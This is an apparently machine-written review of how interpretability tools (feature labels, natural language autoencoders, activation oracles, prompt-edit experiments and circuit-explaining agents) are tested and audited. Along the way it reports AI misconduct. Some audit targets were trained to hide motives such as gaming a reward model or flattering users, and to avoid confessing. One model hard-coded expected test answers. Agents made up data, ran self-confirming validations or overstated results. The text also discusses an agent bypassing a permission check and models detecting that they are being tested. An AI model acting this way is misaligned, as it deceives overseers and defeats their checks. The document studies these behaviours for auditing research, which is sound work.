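The labelling model's notes can also be useful, because they can record doubt that a short label can't convey. In one Neuronpedia record, the model wrote that the excerpts had "a mix of meanings" before suggesting that the feature might relate to the start of clauses. Some newer labels aren't based on excerpts. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a label directly from a feature's direction, so an auditor would have to collect the excerpts separately.

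### What excerpts cannot show

Excerpts show when a feature is active, but not what it does to the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features with similar excerpts about the colour green, both active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from green to red. Inhibiting the second leaves that answer unchanged, but when the question asks for green's hexadecimal colour code, inhibiting it changes the answer to the code for blue.

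Anthropic's researchers collected ten groups of three to five such lookalikes, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the candidates in each group, and scored the rankings so that 0 means it always put the right feature first and random guessing would average 0.5. With excerpts alone, it scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes barely helped (0.446), but adding the later features that it connects to instead improved the score to 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. The sample is small, and excerpts may be more informative in ordinary cases because the researchers chose features that look alike.

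*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a general reason for the gap. Running a model on ordinary text shows how its output varies with the activations that text produces. Switching off a feature can create a combination of activations that no ordinary text produces, so two models could behave identically on all the observed text but differently once the feature is off. Collecting more excerpts of the same kind can't rule this out.

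Someone with access to the model can estimate the effect from its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, gradient estimates correctly predicted the direction of the change in output in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect. Predictions based on how a feature's activity and the output vary together were right in 17% to 35%. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature that a standard method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

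The labels from 2023 had the same weakness. Huang and colleagues copied neuron activations from one prompt into another, for example from a prompt about the year after 2000 into one about the year after 2023. If the neurons represented the year, the model should have answered 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as neurons chosen at random.

Alongside the excerpts, a stored record could include the result of such an intervention, with the prompt, the change to the feature, and the output before and after, so that an auditor could repeat the intervention. The result would still apply only to prompts like the one tested. A test on the grass question alone, for example, would have suggested that the hexadecimal feature does nothing.

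## Explanations read off a model's activations, and how to test them

A stored feature label comes with excerpts that a person can open, but some newer methods describe a model's activations directly in free text, with no pointer to evidence. Storing the activation next to the description doesn't help much, because nobody can read its thousands of numbers. To check the description, an auditor needs other evidence, such as the text that the model was processing, a second measurement of its internal state or an experiment on its behaviour.

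### From activation to text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) relies on a second model to test each description. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The activation verbaliser writes an explanation of an activation, and the activation reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train the pair as follows:

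1. They run the target on a large body of text and save its activations at one layer.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each.
3. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. Without this start, the verbaliser writes nonsense.
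4. The verbaliser receives new activations, with no description to imitate, and writes its own explanations. The reconstructor reads each one and outputs a list of numbers.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser more the closer these numbers are to the original activation. The reconstructor learns at the same time to reduce the remaining error.

The researchers measure the match by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

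FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over many examples. If the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15 and the activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The pairs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after step 3 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

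A high FVE means that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such an explanation can still describe the activation wrongly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that users still judge explanations mainly by the reconstruction score.

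The two models could also develop a private code that people would misread, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this. Rewording the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their points lowered the FVE only slightly, so their ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information.

### False statements in the explanations

Some claims in an explanation can be checked because they are about the text the target was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract each such claim and judge it against the document. About 64% of claims about a document's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims that gave a specific detail. In one case, the NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt for a couplet about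 a rabbit, but the phrase wasn't in the prompt.

Reconstruction improved during training, but the share of false claims stayed roughly flat, so a higher FVE did not make individual claims more reliable. In other models, false claims became more common. Lek, Xia and colleagues slowed this growth in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models by having the second model represent the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, rather than a single best guess (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026).

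Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim is true. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them harmed the reconstruction more. The second sign is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true. In practice, the researchers look for themes that recur across an explanation and its neighbours, and give little weight to isolated details.

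Penalizing false claims directly can also reduce them. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training in which an LLM judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones, which substantially improved accuracy. But when they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

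All these measurements concern claims about the text. An NLA may also write that the model suspects a test or plans to deceive, and no document can confirm that. A judge that rewards accurate descriptions of the text doesn't necessarily make the NLA's claims about the model more accurate.

### Does the reconstructor penalize a baseless sentence?

The "Carthago delenda est" experiment tested what happens to a sentence with no basis in the activation when an NLA is trained, using Qwen2.5-7B as the target model. The researchers ended every description in step 2 with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After step 3, the verbaliser reliably ended its explanations with the same sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 rounds, about an eighth of the total.

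The sentence probably disappeared because it was the same for every activation, not because it was false. Such a sentence, even a true one like "This text contains words," uses up part of the explanation's 150-token limit without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for example by comparing a list to Carthage's merchant networks. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city.

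The result was very different when the false statements varied with the text. In a third version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its descriptions false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained normally, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims true, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. A reconstructor can learn from false statements if they follow a pattern. If a verbaliser always described recipes as texts about dogs, the reconstructor would learn that "dogs" means a recipe.

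A few true words may also account for much of the score. Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to invent everything, and an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The target was also small, and even the normally trained NLA made far more false claims than the one for Opus 4.6. Still, the experiment shows that, for this kind of reader, training removes sentences that don't help reconstruction, whether true or false, and can keep false ones that do.

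A trained reconstructor is also poor at spotting a single false claim. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one to judge which of two explanations fitted an activation better. It picked the activation's own explanation over one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing (35 cases, standard error 6.7 points). The test also treats the original explanation as true, so some comparisons may have been between two partly false explanations. But the reconstructor could compare its output with the real activation, an advantage no human auditor has.

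### How Anthropic corroborated its audit findings

Anthropic has used NLAs to audit models before release. Its researchers treat the explanations as hypotheses and look for other evidence.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

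In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

In both cases, the evidence supports the hypothesis, not the wording of the explanation that suggested it. The faulty training examples would be just as convincing if a researcher had guessed they existed.

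Editing an explanation tests its content more directly. In a toy example, the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, although the edit did not specify which number to choose. This is evidence that the activation contained information about the reward. But the behaviour was brittle, and the setup did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar test that replaced a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", steering worked only about half the time.

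Some findings concern beliefs that nobody can observe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations showed signs of awareness of being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To check such measurements, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests. That supports using NLAs to compare tests. However, a transcript counted as aware if any one of 50 sampled tokens had an explanation that mentioned a test, and sampling more tokens would tend to raise the figure. The result therefore does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 26% of the time.

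### Activation oracles

An NLA describes whatever the verbaliser selects, whereas an activation oracle is a language model that answers the user's question about an activation. The oracle is trained on question-answer pairs, among other data. In a demonstration from Anthropic's *activation oracles*, researchers used an oracle to extract a secret word from a model trained to hint at the word without stating it.

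*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes several problems with the public oracles for Qwen3 models. Their answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and when users press for specifics, the oracles confidently invent them. Correct answers can also be misleading. An activation contains much information about the nearby words, so an oracle can recover the passage and answer as any reader of it would. The paper's term for this is text inversion. Such an answer adds nothing to what an auditor could learn from the transcript.

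The researchers therefore designed three tasks in which recovering the text would not help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all of them. In one task, the oracle had to predict the target's answer to an arithmetic problem before the target had written any of it, but the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

One of these failures, in detecting whether a chain of reasoning had been bent to suit the user's preference, looks less severe under another measure. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that the oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which gave an accuracy of 50% on a task of this kind. But the probabilities behind the answers separated bent reasoning from the rest well, with an AUROC of 0.83.

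Bauer and colleagues also reduced made-up answers by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On the secret-word task, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Checking for agreement helps filter out random errors, but it can't detect text inversion, because an oracle that always paraphrases the passage will give consistent answers.

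An oracle can also answer from its own training. The paper on Qwen3 oracles recommends asking each question again without the activation, which works like removing a retrieved document to see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, there is no evidence that the activation influenced it.

### CHIVE: explanations with an experiment attached

Another way to explain a model's behaviour is to find a change to the prompt that makes the behaviour disappear. The explanation then comes with an experiment that other people can repeat. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE that searches for such changes automatically:

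1. **Sample.** The target model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs. It usually repeats this 5 to 15 times with different edits.
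4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation began with a mistake that Google's open model Gemma-3-27B made about a short piece of code. A function called randomNum takes two numbers, "max" and "min". It picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, "max" and then adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", without changing what the code did, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. It also appeared with the names "upper" and "lower", but not with "multiplier" and "offset". The explanation is that Gemma relied on the names and did not work through the arithmetic.

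Anyone who can run Gemma can repeat this test, and Karvonen and colleagues have released their code and data. An investigation costs about $1 to $2 in calls to the investigator model. The result doesn't depend on the investigator's judgement in the way a written explanation does. When another agent made the same edits from a short description, about 90% of the results held up.

The written explanation is less certain than the experimental results. An investigator can miss a second cause or generalize too far from the edits it tried, so Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured outcomes as ground truth. The explanations also cover only which parts of a prompt matter, not what happens inside the model. For example, renaming the inputs shows that the names affected the answer but doesn't show how the model used them.

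### Do activation tools help to predict the result?

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test tools that read activations. A predictor agent received a transcript, a description of the behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. The claims were initially split evenly between true and false. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or a tool that listed active SAE features with their labels. They could not run the edit, since that would have given them the answer.

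The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The results were similar for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and with different numbers of calls and amounts of text per call.

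The predictors did use what they read. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 became more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one case, a user asked about the goals set by streamers on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. From this, the transcript-only predictor correctly predicted that changing the default would change the answer. The NLA's explanations described Gemma as listing famous streamers. This was plausible because xqc is one, but it led the predictor that read the explanations to predict wrongly that changing the default would have no effect.

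The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. The predictor received an NLA explanation stating the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour (0.6%). Searching the explanations of every token in the transcripts, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised the share to only 1.2%.

Bazzani and Mossing found the same weakness with a different test. They gave a model 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with the same mark on a wrong option. An LLM judge read an NLA explanation and had to decide whether the mark had caused the model's wrong answer. Scores on this test improved only early in training, and none of the researchers' improvements to the NLA helped, although scores on most of their other tests rose. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations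 may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

Training a model to explain itself did not clearly solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on CHIVE's written explanations, then had other models use the resulting self-explanations to predict the effects of new edits. The self-explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones, because the self-explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

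### Finding a hidden motive is a different task

NLAs helped in the auditing test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive was to do whatever it believed the automatic scorer in its training would rate highly. It had learned about the scorer's supposed biases from invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, and it developed odd habits as a result, such as adding chocolate to recipes. To succeed, an auditing agent had to discover the motive behind these habits.

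When agents had no access to the training data, those with an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs, while those without one succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found an NLA explanation that linked this to known biases in the scorer.

This doesn't contradict the CHIVE results, because the two tests measure different things. The auditing agent did not know what it was looking for, so a single unusual phrase could give it the right idea. In CHIVE, the predictor already knew the behaviour and the proposed cause, and had to judge whether the cause produced the behaviour. The hidden motive was also unrelated to the conversation, since a recipe request has nothing to do with automatic scorers, whereas the cause in CHIVE was in the prompt, where a transcript reader could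 see it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves conspicuous traces in activations, which makes implanted behaviour easier to find than behaviour that arises naturally.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the gain. The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered Haiku, which had been trained on the invented documents, so it could have mentioned the biases because of that training rather than because the activation contained them. This makes no difference to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it matters if someone cites the explanation as evidence of what the model was thinking at that moment. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it. When agents could search only the early training data, which included the invented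 documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

A broader benchmark found smaller and less consistent gains from tools of this kind. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied text openings for the target to continue.

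Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training against confessing. AuditBench did not include NLAs, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

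The benchmark also revealed what the researchers call a "tool-to-agent gap". In a separate test, Sheshadri and colleagues had a judge read a tool's output and decide whether it contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Too little use.** Agents that could have the target continue raw text never did so in two thirds of runs.
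- **Distraction.** One tool was meant to make the target more honest, but it often made the target admit to faults it did not have. Agents followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3%.
- **No correct guess from good evidence.** One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. The SAE tool showed features related to competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

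The gap could explain part of the CHIVE result, since a better agent might get more from the same tools, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. In AuditBench, the tool's output often contained the evidence and the agent failed to use it, which better instructions or a more capable agent could fix. In CHIVE, the output almost never contained the causal link, so finding it requires different tools or an experiment.

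The results do conflict with treating an NLA explanation as evidence of why a model acted. Karvonen and colleagues revisited four case studies in the NLA paper, including the Russian replies and the rigged calculator. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training predates the paper, and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the first three guesses included the cause found with the NLA in at least 60% of attempts. The NLA may therefore have contributed less than the case studies suggest, although someone would still have to work out which guess was right.

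The same problem affects statements about what a model believed. Suppose an NLA explanation suggests that an agent bypassed a permission check because it considered the bypass legitimate. As Karvonen and colleagues argue, that is reassuring only if the agent would not have bypassed the check without that belief. An auditor could test this by adding a clear prohibition to the prompt and running the agent again, although the new wording might make the agent suspect it was being tested.

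## Interpretability agents that run experiments

An auditor who tests an explanation by changing a prompt must first decide what to change. Interpretability agents take over this work by proposing explanations of a model's internal parts and designing experiments to test them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains circuits, sets of components inside a model that together carry out a task. This agent receives a list of components that human researchers have already identified, whereas auditing agents that search for a hidden motive have to find out where to look.

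The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Most of the circuit's components are attention heads, which are named by layer and head number, so head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

### The agent's tools and its loop

The agent is Claude Opus 4.1 with instructions, 20 example prompts and four tools:

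- **Attention patterns** show which words a head draws information from.
- **The logit lens** translates a component's output into the next words that it favours.
- **Activation patching** replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes.
- **Token positions** tell the agent where each word is, so that it can aim the other tools.

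Only patching tests whether a component causes anything, and the instructions make it mandatory. The agent studies one component at a time:

1. It reads the results so far, starting with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts.
2. It writes several hypotheses about what the component does.
3. It proposes experiments, often on prompts of its own, and states the purpose of each.
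4. Separate software runs the experiments and returns the results.
5. The agent repeats these steps until it is ready to submit a description of the component with a short summary of the key evidence.

In one run on head 9.9, the first results showed the head attending to whichever person was not the giver. To test whether this depended on giving, the agent tried the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It finally described the head as finding the likely recipient and promoting that person's name. In its summary of evidence, the agent wrote that disabling the head lowers the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. It did not identify the prompts or patching runs that produced this range, so an auditor would have to search the log of tool calls for them.

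Claude is also the first reader of these descriptions. In a separate call, it uses the descriptions and evidence summaries for all the components to group components with similar roles. It runs no further experiments, so a wrong description can put a component in the wrong group.

### Comparing the agent with published research

Haklay and colleagues chose six circuits that other researchers had already explained:

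| Task | Model studied | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: name the recipient | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| IOI: name the recipient | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than: end a war after the year it began | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward blocks | 2 |
| Acronyms: supply the last letter | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects: recall an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
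| Entity tracking: recall what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. GPT-5, as judge, then matched each of the agent's descriptions to a published one. The agent did fairly well but rarely reproduced the published account completely.

A much simpler baseline did about as well as the agent. Claude received a fixed set of tool results for ten prompts and wrote its description in one pass, without running any experiments. The comparison gives no sign that the agent's extra experiments made its answers more accurate. Haklay and colleagues still see an advantage in the agent because it tests its hypotheses on new prompts, which a score for the final answer can't measure.

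Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report a clearer benefit from repeated testing. Their agent revises feature labels after testing them, and a revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels. But up to four revised labels competed with each original, and if all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The agent also revised its labels to improve the same scores that determined the ranking. The system's records are more useful to an auditor than this comparison, because they contain the test prompts, scores and revision history for every hypothesis, including those that lost.

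The published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. In the Pythia circuit, researchers had labelled head 2.6 a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 samples of general text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label could still be right for IOI prompts, where the original researchers used it, but it is a poor general description of the head.

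In the entity-tracking circuit, 40 heads share the label "value fetcher", meaning they should attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. Across 500 prompts, one of these heads attended most to the correct object 90% of the time and another 2% of the time. Of the 40 heads, 28 did so less than half the time. An agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

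### Answers the model already knew

Haklay and colleagues also tested Claude's recall of the IOI circuit without tools. Claude listed every head in five of the six published groups, with two wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

Nothing in the agent's work made it obvious that Claude recognised the task. It never said so, most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, and its answers contained mistakes. In one exception, the one-pass system used the paper's term "name mover" to describe the pattern that head 9.9 follows.

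A correct description with experiments attached therefore may not have come from those experiments. This is post-rationalisation with tool results in place of documents. The log shows that the experiments took place, and they may well support the description. An auditor who repeats the patching on head 9.9 should see the probability fall again, whether Claude worked out the head's role from the experiments or remembered it.

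The evidence supports the description of head 9.9 whether Claude remembered it from published work or derived it from the experiments. The source of the answer matters mainly when deciding whether to trust the agent with a circuit that nobody has studied. Claude would have no published answer to remember for that circuit, so its score on IOI is a useful guide only if the experiments produced that score.

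To measure how much the agent relied on its evidence, the researchers mixed shuffled values into the tool results:

mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Accuracy on IOI barely changed at low values of α but fell substantially above 0.7, so Claude was not simply reciting the paper. But shuffling the results, like replacing a date in a retrieved passage, does not show where the original answer came from. Claude might have remembered the list of roles and used the real results only to decide which role fitted each head, which shuffling would also disrupt.

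Agents that analyse biological data seem to depend less on their evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Claude-based agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit after researchers removed the evidence for the expected answer from the data. Some agents said the data did not support an answer, then gave the expected one anyway. Harmless changes, such as renaming identifiers, altered the answers no more often than rerunning the agent did.

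Memory is probably a greater danger with famous results. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 papers. The model reported remembering 14, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was close to the published value. Asking a model what it remembers is not a complete check, however. Claude Opus 4.1 denied knowing the entity-tracking circuit, yet the mechanism it guessed from one example prompt was broadly similar to the published one.

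In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using 84 small models that implement known programs, such as tracking what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The correct role of each component follows from the program. They left out indirect object identification (IOI) because agents might remember it.

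HyVE is an agent that has to test each hypothesis by intervening on the model. Its developers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 circuits. The two identified the overall task equally often (76.7%), although HyVE described individual components better. Claude Code intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the model, and in the other four it guessed the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. Someone who saw only the task descriptions could not have told which of these Claude Code had done.

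Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers. HyVE needs such a record because it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation when three rounds of testing fail to confirm one. The record has to mark that explanation as tentative for any model that reads it later.

### Swapping heads that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not depend on published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). The researchers swap each set separately on 40 prompts and calculate a distance between the heads:

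dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's next-word probabilities, and it is 0 if nothing changes. A silhouette score then shows how well the heads fit their groups. For each head, it compares the average distance to the rest of its own group, a, with the average distance to the nearest other group, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

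A score near 1 means the head is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The table averages the scores over all the heads in a circuit. For the agent and the one-pass system, it also averages over several runs.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (GPT-2 small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
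| IOI (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping on every task, but their average scores were near or below zero. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published ones, which suggests the score measures something real.

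The test checks only which heads belong together, so an agent that grouped the name-copying heads correctly but described them as tracking punctuation would score the same as one that described them correctly. Two heads that have little effect on the chosen prompts would also seem interchangeable. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

### Evidence that another agent can run

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note recent calls for interpretability claims that other people can falsify and reproduce. A short summary of evidence is not enough for that. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, therefore built MechEvalAgent, an agent that evaluates finished interpretability projects and requires each to come as a bundle:

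| Part | What it contains | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The goal, the hypothesis and the intended method | See whether the project quietly changed its method |
| Code | The experiments as the researcher ran them | Run them; see whether they compute what the report describes |
| Data | The inputs to the experiments | Repeat the experiments on the same examples |
| Walkthrough | A guide to the code and data | Find out whether the instructions are complete |
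| Report | The results and conclusions | Compare the conclusions with the recorded numbers |

For projects by AI agents, the bundle also includes the instructions that people gave the agent. Human researchers rarely publish a plan, so for their projects Bai and colleagues extracted the goals and methods from the published papers.

MechEvalAgent works in notebooks through Scribe, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* recommends notebooks because they keep everything from an experiment together. The company's agent gives each notebook a timestamp and a descriptive title so people can review the experiment later. Agents that worked with ordinary scripts left many near-identical files with confusing names.

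A notebook records what happened, but other people may not be able to run it. According to *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026), most published notebooks fail in a clean environment because they often depend on undocumented software versions, data or execution order. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) cites earlier research in which 24% of notebooks ran and 4% gave the same output.

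Code that runs can also be misleading. Goodfire found that agents sometimes made up data when a bug stopped them from getting real results, or mistook a bug for a breakthrough. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes an agent whose "validation" of an IOI-style circuit checked only whether each component was on the list the agent had started with. That check would pass on every rerun without testing the circuit.

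MechEvalAgent therefore does more than run the code. It gives pass-or-fail verdicts on three aspects of a project:

- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the recorded results, and does the code follow the plan? Are the effects large enough to matter, and does the report state how uncertain they are?
- **Reproducibility.** Does each block of code run and compute what it should? An agent then repeats the experiment from the plan and code in a new session. It can't open the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the two sets of results, which must agree to within 5%.
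- **Generalisability.** Does the finding also hold for another model or for new inputs? If the project proposes a method, does the method work on a similar task? The evaluator has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or input, and a single example is enough to pass.

Checking a finding on one new example is a weak test, since the finding can hold there and fail for most others. In some cases, the evaluator checked only that the early layers of a new model had a similar function, which the human experts considered insufficient.

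### The correlation that came back higher

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. AI agents had tried to replicate known findings in ten of them and had investigated open questions, such as how a model detects sarcasm, in another ten. Human researchers had produced the remaining ten. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

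One replication concerned the acronym circuit. The agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit matched the full model. MechEvalAgent repeated the experiment and got 0.72, a difference of more than 8%, in all three of its evaluation runs. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention, while MechEvalAgent had followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The human expert who reviewed the project had found no problem.

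MechEvalAgent found the discrepancy because it followed the description of the experiment. If it had rerun the original code, it would presumably have got 0.66 and found nothing wrong. The higher figure does not refute the agent's conclusion, and the two runs found overlapping circuits. But it does reveal an undisclosed choice about the data, which could just as easily have made the result look better than it was.

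Other errors were visible without running anything. In the IOI replication, the agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the expected circuit. But in its own test, the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the full model's performance, and the negative sign means that the circuit tended to favour the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published finding. Because the test result was available, an auditor only had to compare it with the claim to find the error.

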